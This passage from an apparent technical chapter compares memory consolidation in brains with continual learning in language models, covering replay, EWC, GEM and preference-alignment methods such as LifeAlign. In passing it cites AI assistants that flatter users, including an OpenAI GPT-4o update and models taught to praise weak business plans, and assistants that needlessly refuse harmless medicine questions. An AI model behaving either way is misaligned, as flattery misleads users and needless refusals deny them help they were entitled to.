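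Feedback that fits a model's existing behaviour carries less risk of interference, but the fit is not evidence that the lesson is good. A developer therefore can't rely on fit alone to decide which feedback goes straight into the weights. The correction about painkillers might fit, if the assistant already answers most medicine questions plainly and refuses only a few. But a lesson to praise weak business plans would also fit a model that already flatters its users.

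Recalling a consolidated memory can open it to change for a while before it stabilises again, a process called reconsolidation. In 2000, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone and later played it again. They then gave some of the rats a drug that blocks protein production in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. These rats largely lost their fear of the tone, but the drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone again. The brain's state during recall also seems to matter. In 2011, Diekelmann and colleagues reported that reactivating a memory made it easier to disrupt when people were awake but more stable when they were asleep.

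A language model has no direct counterpart to reconsolidation, because answering a question doesn't change its weights. Still, the comparison suggests that developers who store old examples for replay would benefit from rechecking them when new feedback contradicts them. If the stored examples include refusals of harmless questions about painkillers, replaying them unchanged would teach the model the same error that users complained about.

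### Attitudes and sleep

The studies so far concern facts, places and fears. A few experiments come closer to values by testing whether sleep can consolidate a change in attitude. Most of them use targeted memory reactivation, in which an experimenter pairs something a person learns with a sound or smell, then presents the same cue during sleep to prompt replay of that memory. *An update on recent advances in targeted memory reactivation during sleep* (Carbone and Diekelmann, 2024) reviews the technique.

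In *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep* (2015), Hu, Antony and colleagues tried this with 40 White participants from a university community. They measured bias with the implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort faces and words when the categories match a stereotype and when they contradict it. A score of 0 means no bias. The participants then practised responding to pairs that contradict stereotypes, such as women's faces with science words and Black faces with positive words. The gender and race training each had their own sound. The average score fell from 0.559 to 0.335.

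The participants then took a 90-minute nap. While they were in deep sleep, the experimenters quietly played one of the two sounds, on average 258 times. When the participants woke, the bias paired with that sound (the cued bias) had fallen further, while the other had not changed significantly. A week later, the cued bias was about the same as before the nap, and the uncued bias had risen. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (P = 0.037).

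This comparison uses scores from after the training as its baseline. When Hu and colleagues instead compared the scores after a week with those from before the training, the cued and uncued biases did not differ significantly in how much they had changed (P = 0.497). They nonetheless pointed out that the cued bias had fallen significantly from its original level and the uncued bias had not. Aczel, Palfi and colleagues (2015), in a commentary on *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep*, objected that a significant change in one bias and a non-significant change in the other do not show a significant difference between them. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against one. Theirs was 0.72, so the data were inconclusive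 about whether the cue had a lasting benefit.

Humiston and Wamsley (2019), in *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep: A failure to replicate*, repeated the experiment with 31 students, using the original team's tasks and sounds. Their study had a 90% chance of detecting an immediate effect as large as the original. They found no effect of the cue after the nap or a week later. The cued bias rose slightly during the nap, from 0.21 to 0.31, and the uncued bias fell from 0.30 to 0.25, but neither change was significant. When they pooled the immediate results of both studies, the estimated benefit was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which they considered hard to detect and of little practical use.

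The training itself may have reduced bias. In the replication, bias was still lower after a week than at the start, with or without the cue. But neither study had a group that took the tests without training, so practice at the tests could explain the drop.

The original team later reanalysed its brain recordings in *Targeted memory reactivation during sleep influences social bias* (2022). Participants who benefited more had tended to hear the sounds at a particular phase of the slow brain waves of deep sleep, and their brains had responded with more low-frequency power. This suggests a mechanism and a way to improve the method. The reanalysis does not counter the failed replication, because it used data from the same 40 people.

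Cues during sleep do seem to help memory in general a little. *Promoting memory consolidation during sleep*, a meta-analysis by a team that included Hu and Paller from the original bias study, combined 91 experiments with 2,004 participants and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. Small studies with positive results were over-represented. Most corrections for this reduced the benefit to between 0.13 and 0.21, and the most severe one eliminated it. The effect was significant for tests of recall but not for people's ratings of how they felt or thought about the material, which are more like attitudes than recall is.

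*Modulating social learning-induced evaluation updating during human sleep* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to preference feedback. It analyses data from 34 people who rated 48 snacks and then saw ratings they believed came from fellow students. A program had generated these by raising or lowering each person's own rating by up to three points, or leaving it unchanged. Participants moved their ratings towards those of their supposed peers, and by the next morning they had moved further. Hearing the names of half the snacks during the night did not affect this shift, and three days later the extra movement was no longer significant.

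Chen and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed awake, so sleep may have played no part in the overnight change. But the influence of made-up feedback did persist overnight. If a developer stored a batch of misleading preferences for a day and then trained a model on them, the delay alone would probably not remove their influence either.

No newer direct replication of the bias experiment appears to exist. In *Updating social evaluation during sleep*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the replication record as mixed and report a different experiment. They introduced 76 people to two faces with names and descriptions, then played one of the names during a nap, together with positive traits that the participants had not heard before. Afterwards, participants liked the person with that name better and showed a more favourable implicit attitude, although none of them could recall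 any of the traits from the recording.

That result needs its own replication. If it holds up, new material can shift a person's attitude during sleep without giving them a chance to judge whether it is true. A buffer, by contrast, is supposed to allow careful review.

### From a brain to a language model

Developers have reason to take interference seriously even if they doubt the sleep studies. McClelland and colleagues derived their case for slow, mixed learning from artificial networks and then used it to explain the brain, so applying it to artificial networks does not require extrapolating from biology. The sampling argument applies even more broadly, to anything that estimates a pattern from a stream of single cases. The size of the interference effect remains uncertain. Rumelhart's network had eight units in the layer that represented each plant or animal, and a language model with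 billions of weights may have far more room to keep a new lesson separate from old ones.

The timing of consolidation in the brain is a poor guide to how long a developer should hold a complaint. Estimates range from two days or less for familiar material in rats to 15 years or more in some human patients. Mixing new experiences with old ones takes the neocortex time because the old ones have to recur or the hippocampus has to replay them. A developer with an archive can mix a thousand new complaints with a million old examples in one afternoon, so the theory supports mixing much more strongly than waiting. Waiting can still be worthwhile if someone checks the complaints in the meantime, but that benefit has no clear parallel in the hippocampus, which stores what happened and favours what was striking or rewarding.

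We can also learn little about values from evidence about facts. In the penguin simulation, the researchers had a complete set of correct answers and could measure any damage exactly. No such set exists for how frank an assistant should be with a founder who has asked for encouragement. Old examples of good behaviour are earlier judgments, and mixing them in preserves their mistakes too. The attitude experiments might have filled this gap, but their best-known result did not replicate. Even a reliable result would have concerned the strength of a lesson that the experimenters had already chosen.

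Unlike a person, a developer can try out a change in values on a copy and discard it if it makes the copy dishonest. The developer can start two copies of the assistant from the same checkpoint, train one on the complaints alone and the other on the complaints mixed with old examples, and compare both with the original before releasing either. McClelland and colleagues could run their penguin comparison because both runs began from the same saved weights. However, such comparisons only reveal changes that are measured. McClelland and colleagues tested their network on robins and canaries as well as penguins, whereas OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

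## Replay and other ways to protect what a network has learned

Training a very small network on penguins alone damaged what it knew about other birds. Researchers have mostly used facts and skills to study whether large language models forget in the same way, because it is usually clear whether an answer about a capital city or a piece of code is right. Their results test the second premise, that training on new feedback alone damages earlier learning, without requiring a judgment about which values are good.

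### Why new data overwrites old learning

A training program measures the loss on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. The program then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η × g_new

Here θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and g_new is the gradient on the new examples. The old examples do not appear in the formula, so the step lowers the new loss regardless of its effect on anything else. For a small step, the effect on the old loss is roughly:

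change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the old-task and new-task gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A training step on the new task also improves performance on the old task if the dot product is positive, and worsens it if the dot product is negative. Many steps that worsen it produce catastrophic forgetting.

The damage often starts slowly. When a network has just mastered the old task, the gradient of the old task's loss is close to zero, so the first step of new training does little harm. Suppose a network has a single weight θ, the old loss is 1.5 × θ², lowest at θ = 0, and the new loss is 0.5 × (θ − 1)², lowest at θ = 1. If training on the new task starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.1 and raises the old loss to only 0.015. After ten steps, the weight is 0.65 and the old loss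 is 0.64. With further training, the weight approaches 1 and the old loss approaches 1.5.

One short update on complaints about needless refusals might do little damage to the chat assistant's general caution, but a hundred such updates in the same direction could do a lot.

### Three remedies

Experience replay puts the old examples back into the calculation:

1. The program stores examples in a buffer as they arrive.
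2. For each batch, it draws a fraction α at random from the buffer and fills the rest with new examples.
3. It takes one gradient step on the whole batch.

If the buffer has room for only m examples, the program can use reservoir sampling, which keeps the nth example with probability m/n and overwrites a random stored one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. Reinforcement learning systems often discard the oldest examples instead, because those come from an outdated version of the model.

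The mixing ratio α is the share of each batch drawn from old examples. If a developer instead pooled 1,000 new complaints with a million old examples and sampled from the whole set, the complaints would make up only about 0.1% of each batch, and the model would learn from them slowly. Fixing α at 25% keeps new material at three quarters of each batch, however large the archive grows. The program then has to process 1/(1 − α) examples in total for every new one, which is about 1.33 when α is 25% and 2 when it is 50%.

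Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during later training. After the old task, it records each weight's value θ*_i and an importance score F_i. It then trains on the new task with a penalty for moving important weights:

loss = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, and the developer sets λ, the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to weight i, which is an estimate of how sensitive the answers are to that weight.

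In the single-weight example, let λF be 3. The total loss is 0.5 × (θ − 1)² + 1.5 × θ², and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

(θ − 1) + 3θ = 0, so θ = 0.25

The weight moves a quarter of the way to the new target. This achieves 44% of the possible improvement on the new task and causes 6% of the damage that training on the new task alone would eventually do. In general, the weight stops at 1/(1 + λF), so it reaches 0.5 if λF is 1 and 0.1 if λF is 9. Raising λ protects more of the old learning but allows less new learning, which is the stability–plasticity trade-off.

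In a network with billions of weights, EWC directs change towards those that matter little to the old task. Under the same pull, for example, a weight with a λF of 0.1 would move to 0.91. But the penalty only approximates the old loss. It is most accurate near the old values, and it treats each weight separately, although the right change to one weight often depends on others.

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also published in 2017, stores old examples but uses them as a check on each step. The program calculates both gradients, and if their dot product is zero or positive, it takes the step as usual. If the product is negative, it removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old one. With one old task, the corrected gradient is:

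g = g_new − [ (g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old) ] × g_old

For example, if g_new is (1, −3) and g_old is (1, 1), their dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (2, −2). A small step along it leaves the old loss roughly unchanged and gives 80% of the improvement on the new task that the uncorrected gradient would give. With several old tasks, GEM computes the gradient closest to g_new that conflicts with none of them.

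GEM can be stricter than EWC. In the single-weight example, GEM allows the first step, from 0 to 0.1, because the gradient of the old loss is zero at 0. After that, every step towards 1 would raise the old loss, so the correction cancels it and the weight stays at 0.1. GEM therefore works best when a network has other ways to learn the new task.

### How much language models forget, and how much replay helps

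The largest recent replay experiment concerns continual pretraining, in which a model already trained on a huge body of text is trained further on new text. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of four sizes on 100 billion tokens of English, then on 100 billion each of French and German. The table shows the loss on English text after the English stage and again after the German stage. A lower loss means better prediction.

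| Weights in the model | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.60 → 4.70 | 3.20 → 4.03 | 3.00 → 3.60 |
| 560 million | 3.30 → 4.20 | 2.90 → 3.53 | 2.55 → 3.12 |
| 1 billion | 3.00 → 3.70 | 2.50 → 2.78 | 2.30 → 2.50 |
| 6 billion | 1.90 → 2.00 | 1.20 → 1.30 | 1.10 → 1.17 |

Replay clearly reduced forgetting in the three smaller models. In the 1-billion-weight model, for example, the English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and by 0.28 with 25% replay. But the replay models were already better at English before the French training began, probably because replay during the English stage gave them extra training on English, so comparing only the final losses would exaggerate how much replay reduces forgetting. The largest model's English loss rose by just 0.10 with or without 25% replay, which fits the suggestion that a bigger network has more room to store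 new learning separately from old.

The same experiment added Reptile, a form of gradient alignment that takes little compute. Every 500 batches, the program undid nine-tenths of the change those batches had made to the weights. This approximately favours solutions in which gradients from different batches agree, so it serves the same purpose as GEM without checking each step. On three English benchmarks, the 6-billion-weight model averaged 69.3 without either method, 75.5 with 25% replay and 76.8 with both. A model trained on all three languages together scored 76.0.

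Fine-tuning on narrow tasks can do more damage. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks in turn, including meeting summaries, Python code and science questions. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks after the later ones:

BWT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (a_i,N − a_i,i), summed over the first N − 1 tasks

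N is the number of tasks, a_i,i is the score on task i immediately after training on it, and a_i,N is the score on task i after the last task. Negative backward transfer means forgetting. With Qwen2.5-7B, backward transfer was −13.93 without replay and −4.27 when old examples equal to 1% of the new data were mixed in. Each task had 5,000 training examples, so 1% was only 50 old examples, and by the last task these came from seven earlier tasks.

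Backward transfer improved to −2.29 when the latest checkpoint wrote new answers to the old questions and the program replayed only the highest-scoring ones. Replaying the low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, so the quality check mattered. Backward transfer was −0.65 with ten times as many replayed answers.

Low forgetting can also mean that a model learned little in the first place, since a model that learned nothing would have a perfect backward transfer of zero. One method in the comparison had a backward transfer of −1.00, forgetting less than the 1% replay method did, but its average final score was 61.2, against 65.5 for replay with fresh answers. On meeting summaries, the two scored 27.8 and 63.8.

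### Fifty edits in a row

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, tested replay over a long series of small updates, which is closer to how a developer might act on user feedback. Their method puts a new fact in the prompt and has the model write and answer questions to which the fact is relevant. It then trains the model to respond the same way without the fact in the prompt. The training changes only newly added weights and keeps all earlier additions frozen.

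To protect earlier edits, the program keeps the old questions but none of the source texts. Before each update, the latest version of the model answers those questions again, and the program mixes the questions and new answers into the training data. It also mixes in some general questions with answers from the original model.

After 50 factual edits to a model with 14 billion weights, the better of two variants recovered 88.9% of the improvement gained by putting the facts in the prompt. For example, if the model scored 10% without the facts and 90% with them in the prompt, it would score about 81% after training. This variant also kept 99.8% of the model's performance on other material. The strongest competing method recovered only 28.5% of the improvement.

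Zhang and colleagues then removed the old edit questions and tracked accuracy on the first 25 facts through 25 more edits. With replay, accuracy stayed above 96% in both variants. Without replay, it fell to 40.5% in the variant that widened the network's layers and to 8.0% in the one that used low-rank adapters. Frozen weights still combine with whatever a later update adds, so putting each lesson in its own adapter does not guarantee that the network retains it.

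This is strong evidence for the second premise when it comes to facts. It is weaker evidence about general behaviour, because the better variant stated the edited facts correctly 95.3% of the time but used them correctly in further reasoning only 49.4% of the time. A core disposition has to carry over to new situations, much as an edited fact has to carry over to further reasoning. The team also trained models to adopt personas, but only one at a time, since the chosen instructions could conflict.

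### Learning from the model's own answers

Fine-tuning experiments often use supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from a human expert or another model. Reinforcement learning instead uses the model's own answers, which researchers call on-policy data. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train on feedback, so the case for replay is weaker if this method causes little forgetting.

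In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training by training dozens of models with different settings. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

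In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B learned arithmetic puzzles, supervised training raised its accuracy on them by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average score on other tests, including two on safety, by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the puzzles by 60.4 points without lowering that average. The gap was narrower for instruction following, where supervised training gained 25.2 points and lost 27.8 on other tests, while reinforcement learning gained 18.4 and lost 3.4.

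A likely explanation is that most tasks have many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Supervised training moves the model towards one set of answers, which may be far from that behaviour. For example, training on a pharmacist's written reply about painkillers might change the assistant's vocabulary and tone as well as its decision to answer.

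Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the KL divergence, which compares how likely the original and the trained model are to give each answer. Measured on the new task alone, it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models and 96% in a small network that classified images. In the small network, weight changes, scaled by importance as in EWC, accounted for only 58%. Changes in a model's answers may therefore predict forgetting better than changes in its weights. However, Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the rule sometimes failed in their experiments.

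They also looked for the cause of the advantage. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on correct answers generated by the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. This matters for a buffer because stored answers become outdated. A developer could store the user's question and the verdict on the complaint, then have the current model write new answers shortly before training.

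How supervised training compares with reinforcement learning also depends on the source of the training answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on answers from a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. On one hard science test, the Qwen model with supervised training beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

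### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Average scores can hide forgetting. If a model learns to solve 20 new problems and forgets how to solve 10 old ones, its total still rises by 10. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's current success rate on each problem with its best rate so far, and calls the average gap "unrecovered loss".

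One study found considerable forgetting even when the training problems stayed the same throughout. Its reinforcement learning method compares several answers to one problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all the answers are right or all are wrong. The set of problems the model learns from shifts as the model changes, and it can drift away from earlier solutions. If it stops finding any correct answer to a problem, it can no longer relearn that problem from its own attempts.

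Replaying earlier correct answers reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. For an 8-billion-weight model trained on mathematics, replay cut this loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised the share of correct answers from 34.4% to 41.3%. The exception was a type of number puzzle, where the model without replay stopped learning early and so had little to forget. Replay still raised the final score on those puzzles from 31.8% to 58.6%.

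One experiment by Shen and colleagues comes unusually close to comparing direct writing with a buffer. They saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training of two fresh copies of the starting model. One copy saw the answers in the order the run had produced them, and the other saw them in random order. Training in the original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. When a Llama model learned to program, unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order, and the final scores were 53.2% and 57.0%, respectively.

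Order of arrival did give larger gains during training in all six settings and a higher final score in two. The answers came from a model's training run, and user complaints may not follow such a systematic order. Still, the overall result is a reason to collect feedback and shuffle it, even when every item is correct.

The second premise is therefore too strong. Supervised training on unfamiliar answers can severely damage what a network has learned, while reinforcement learning can leave unrelated skills almost intact but still lose particular solutions. Replay helps in both cases, and sometimes a few dozen old examples are enough. But these results, like the penguin simulation, support mixing in old examples much more than waiting a long time.

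### Storage, computing and privacy

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, rates replay as the method that needs the most storage, though replay does not slow the finished model's answers. Disk space is fairly cheap, and the pretraining experiments kept their buffer on disk. EWC avoids storing old examples but needs two extra numbers for each weight, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion weights. GEM must store examples and calculate a gradient on them at each step.

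Replay can require more computing as the number of updates grows. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) trained a small model on five subjects in turn, using a separate expert model as the teacher for each. Without replay, the final model scored 6.2 points below one trained on all five together. Using the previous version of the model as the teacher for earlier subjects recovered 3.8 of those points when the subjects shared a fixed amount of replay, and 5.8 when each earlier subject received seven replay steps per stage.

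The more effective schedule needed 70 replay steps over five stages. It would need 315 over ten stages, because every new stage has more earlier subjects to revisit. The schedule also lowered the score on the newest subject compared with the shared budget.

Methods that need less compute can make an assistant less cautious without lowering its average benchmark score, so a developer who chose a method by that score could miss the change. Qiu also combined the experts' weights one stage at a time without training. The resulting model beat every trained version on the average of 14 benchmarks, but an evaluator judged it safe on only 19.6% of prompts in a test of harmful requests.

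Privacy problems are harder to solve by adding hardware. Chen, Sun and colleagues call privacy an unresolved concern whenever a developer has to keep raw examples. The chat assistant's replay buffer could contain details of people's medicines and unpublished business plans. Cortex regenerates the answers, but this doesn't remove private details from the questions. A developer could replace the real questions with invented ones on the same subject, but would have to check that these still protect the same behaviour.

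If a founder later asks the company to delete a plan, an engineer can remove it from the buffer. But updates that already replayed the plan may have left traces in the weights, and deleting the stored copy does not remove those traces.

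## Consolidating one set of preferences after another

Replay makes sense only if the old examples are still worth learning. Examples of facts usually are, and when a fact changes, a developer can look up the current version. Preferences are harder, because new feedback can contradict old feedback without showing that the old feedback was wrong. Suppose the raters who helped train the chat assistant last year preferred frank reviews of business plans, and this month's founders prefer encouraging ones. If the model becomes gentler, it has lost an earlier preference, but someone has to decide which group should prevail before anyone can tell whether the model has become worse.

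Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish two problems in their survey of continual learning. In alignment forgetting, good behaviour the model had already learned degrades, while in alignment conflict, two incompatible norms apply at once. They find that most current methods address only forgetting.

If DPO training mixes replayed preference pairs with new ones that contradict them on the same question, the average loss is lowest when σ(r) for an answer equals the share of pairs that favour it. Suppose three quarters of the pairs are new and favour encouragement, while the other quarter, replayed from last year, favour frankness. Training then pushes σ(r) for encouragement towards 0.75. A developer who chose 25% replay to limit forgetting has therefore also given last year's raters a quarter of the weight in resolving this conflict.

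### Losing a preference that nobody contradicted

New feedback can also weaken earlier preferences that it does not contradict. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one preference and then another. They tested four pairs of preferences, each in both orders. The table shows accuracy on the earlier preference, which is the share of test pairs where training had shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The original model scores 50% by definition.

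| Dataset | Earlier preference | Later preference | Accuracy on the earlier one, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose | Coherent | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent | Verbose | 66.0% → 57.0% |
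| UltraFeedback | Follows instructions | Honest | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honest | Follows instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% |

Honesty and instruction following helped each other, at least as UltraFeedback defines them. Training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%. The worst loss came from training on harmlessness after helpfulness in HH-RLHF, which reduced the average size of the learned preference for helpful answers by 68.8%.

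Yet Bhandari and colleagues found no contradiction between the two HH-RLHF datasets. No pair had its label reversed between them, and fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped. The old and new gradients did not oppose each other either. Their average cosine lay between −0.007 and 0.028 across all eight runs, where −1 means direct opposition and 0 a right angle. The researchers suspect that the cause is gradual drift or the absence of old examples. They call the gradient evidence suggestive, since it covers only adapter weights and compares the new gradient with a single fixed batch of old examples.

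A method that looks for direct conflicts between old and new training could therefore miss much of the damage. If the assistant learns to be more careful about medicines, it may become less helpful on other topics, although nobody who complained asked for that.

### CPPO and COPR

Two earlier methods gave different answers to the question of which preference should prevail, though neither was built around it.

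In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when policies and public attitudes kept changing, as a reason for models to keep learning. Their method extends PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It gives each sampled answer a learning weight, which controls how strongly the model learns from the answer's reward, and a retention weight, which controls how strongly the answer's probability is kept close to what it was under the previous model. Both weights rise for likely answers that score well and fall for unlikely answers that score badly. For likely answers that score badly and unlikely answers that score well, the learning weight rises and the retention weight falls.

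What the model keeps therefore depends on the newest reward signal. If founders' complaints have trained the reward model to give criticism low scores, a frank review becomes a likely answer with a low reward, and CPPO stops protecting it. CPPO would stop protecting a needless refusal for the same reason. The experiment did not test such a reversal, because both of its tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other topics. After the second task, the score on the first had risen by 0.16 with CPPO and fallen by 0.08 with ordinary PPO, on a scale where human summaries scored about 2.9.

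*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave more protection to old preferences. For each earlier task, it stores some examples, along with targets for how probable each answer should be relative to the others. If the model moves further from those targets than it was when the new task began, a penalty grows until the model moves back. Across three tasks (answering questions, summarising posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone), COPR averaged 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.758 for DPO with 5% replay and 0.742 for CPPO. If a new preference really contradicted an old one, the growing penalty would tend to restore the old one, whether or not it was good.

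### How LifeAlign consolidates an update

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, borrowed more from memory research. Their method has a buffer of old examples, a short-term memory and a step that merges this memory into a long-term one. Training starts from the DPO loss and multiplies it by a factor:

loss = −(1 − σ(r))² × log σ(r)

Here r means the same as in DPO, and the reference is the model before any of this preference training. When r is large, the model has already learned the preference and the factor is close to zero, so training focuses on pairs the model still gets wrong. The last column of the table compares how strongly each loss pushes r up. The two right-hand columns differ because the factor changes with r.

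| r | σ(r) | Factor | Push on r, compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 118% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.7% |

Li and colleagues write that the factor stays close to 1 whenever r is zero or negative, but it is only 0.25 when r is zero. An entirely new preference therefore starts with a weaker update than DPO would give it.

A complaint produces a stronger gradient if it contradicts earlier training. Suppose earlier training brought r to 3 for a pair that prefers a frank review to flattery. If a founder's complaint reverses that pair, the reversed pair has an r of −3. At the start of training, its gradient is over 3,500 times as large as that of the replayed original, compared with 20 times under DPO. The original's gradient grows as its r falls, and with equal numbers of each pair the two would balance at r = 0. The loss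 therefore gives the most weight to pairs that conflict with the model's current preferences, which could be a lesson it has forgotten or a request for flattery.

The buffer has a fixed size. For each new dataset, the program shuffles the stored examples in with the new ones and trains on both. It then adds a random 20% of the new dataset to the buffer, discarding the oldest examples if there is no room. No one checks whether the stored preferences were right.

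Training changes only an adapter. The change from learning one dataset is the short-term memory, which the program refines in two ways before merging it.

The program begins by removing what Li and colleagues regard as noise. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a number for its strength. The program keeps the strongest patterns until they account for 90% of the total squared strength. If the strengths are 6, 3, 1 and 1, their squares are 36, 9, 1 and 1. The strongest pattern accounts for 77% of the total and the strongest two for 96%, so the program keeps two and drops the rest. This may well remove random errors. But it could also drop a rare lesson about a dangerous dose, which might leave only a weak pattern, and keep a bias that most founders share, which would leave a strong one.

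Next, the program compares the update with earlier ones. It writes each update as a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in the space of possible weight changes. It then splits the new update into a part p, which can be built by combining past updates, and a remainder o, which is at right angles to all of them. The refined update is:

refined update = o + λ × p

With λ at 0.5, the value Li and colleagues chose, the program keeps half of the overlapping part and all of the rest. Suppose there are only two weights and the past update changed only the first. A new update of (−4, 3) has an overlapping part of (−4, 0), which the program halves, leaving an update of (−2, 3).

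An update of (4, 3), which continues in the old direction, would become (2, 3). The projection shrinks the part of an update that lies along the old direction regardless of its sign, so LifeAlign reduces agreement with past updates as much as it reduces contradiction. GEM changes the new gradient only when it conflicts with the old one.

Li and colleagues found that performance peaked at λ = 0.5. They say that lower values preserve too little old knowledge and higher values restrict new learning, but their formula implies the opposite, because it blocks every change along past directions at λ = 0 and allows the whole denoised update at λ = 1.

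Finally, the program adds the refined update to the long-term adapter weights and to the record of past updates. These steps use only the numbers in the update, and the method does not test the model's behavior before the merge.

### Six datasets in sequence

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn: one each for general instructions, human-written answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, further safety training, and truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the average of two scores for overlap with a reference answer and one score from an AI judge.

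| Method | Backward transfer | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| GEM | −11.90 | 25.93 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| CPPO | −8.40 | 25.89 |
| Plain replay | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| LifeAlign | 0.91 | 37.67 |
| Joint training on all six | – | 38.00 |

LifeAlign nearly matched joint training, and its positive backward transfer means that training on later datasets slightly improved performance on earlier ones. This is good evidence that a developer can add several sets of preferences one after another with little average loss. It supports the part of the third premise about mixing old and new examples. The experiment did not test waiting, because every method received each dataset all at once.

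Some of the forgetting may have come from supervised training rather than preference training. Every method used supervised training on each dataset first, then preference training at one twentieth of the learning rate. Supervised training can cause severe forgetting by itself, so the −13.36 is probably a poor estimate of the forgetting that a series of preference updates alone would cause.

When the researchers removed parts of the method in an ablation, consolidation seemed to help more than the new loss. With neither, backward transfer was −4.98 and final performance was 31.63, about the same as plain replay. The new loss alone brought these to −2.49 and 34.50, and consolidation alone brought them to −0.41 and 36.21. Consolidation both denoises the update and shrinks part of it, and the ablation does not separate these two effects. It also does not include a version that only makes every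 update smaller, which might reduce forgetting too.

LifeAlign's advantage over plain replay was smaller on other models. With Mistral-7B, it led by an average of 1.4 points, down from 5.5 with Qwen, and its backward transfer was 1.76 on one overlap score, −1.10 on the other and −1.74 according to the judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, it led by 1.8 points and all three backward transfer figures were positive. Reversing the order of the datasets made little difference with Qwen, where the judge's backward transfer figure was 0.51 for LifeAlign and −3.41 for plain replay.

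Averages also hide differences between the datasets. On harmlessness, the judge gave LifeAlign 54.4 and EWC 61.8. On helpfulness, LifeAlign scored 46.5, while a separate model trained only on that dataset scored 55.1. A developer who cared mostly about harmlessness and helpfulness might not choose the method with the best average.

### What the scores can show about values

The overlap scores, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, compare the wording of an answer with a reference. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of one to four words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "You can take both on the same day" and the assistant answers "You cannot take both on the same day", seven of the eight words match, so ROUGE-L is about 88 out of 100. BLEU-4 is about 71, higher than LifeAlign's score on any of the six datasets. So an answer can score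 well while giving the opposite advice, and a good answer can score badly because it uses different words.

The AI judge, a DeepSeek model, is better suited because it can detect the "not". It marks each answer from 1 to 10, using separate instructions for each dataset and a reference answer as the standard. If the reference flatters the founder, the judge may mark a frank answer down. The score is a reasonable measure of forgetting because it reflects whether the model still answers largely in line with the dataset's preferences, but it doesn't measure whether those preferences were right. Testing on the same six kinds of prompt also doesn't show whether a disposition carries over to other subjects.

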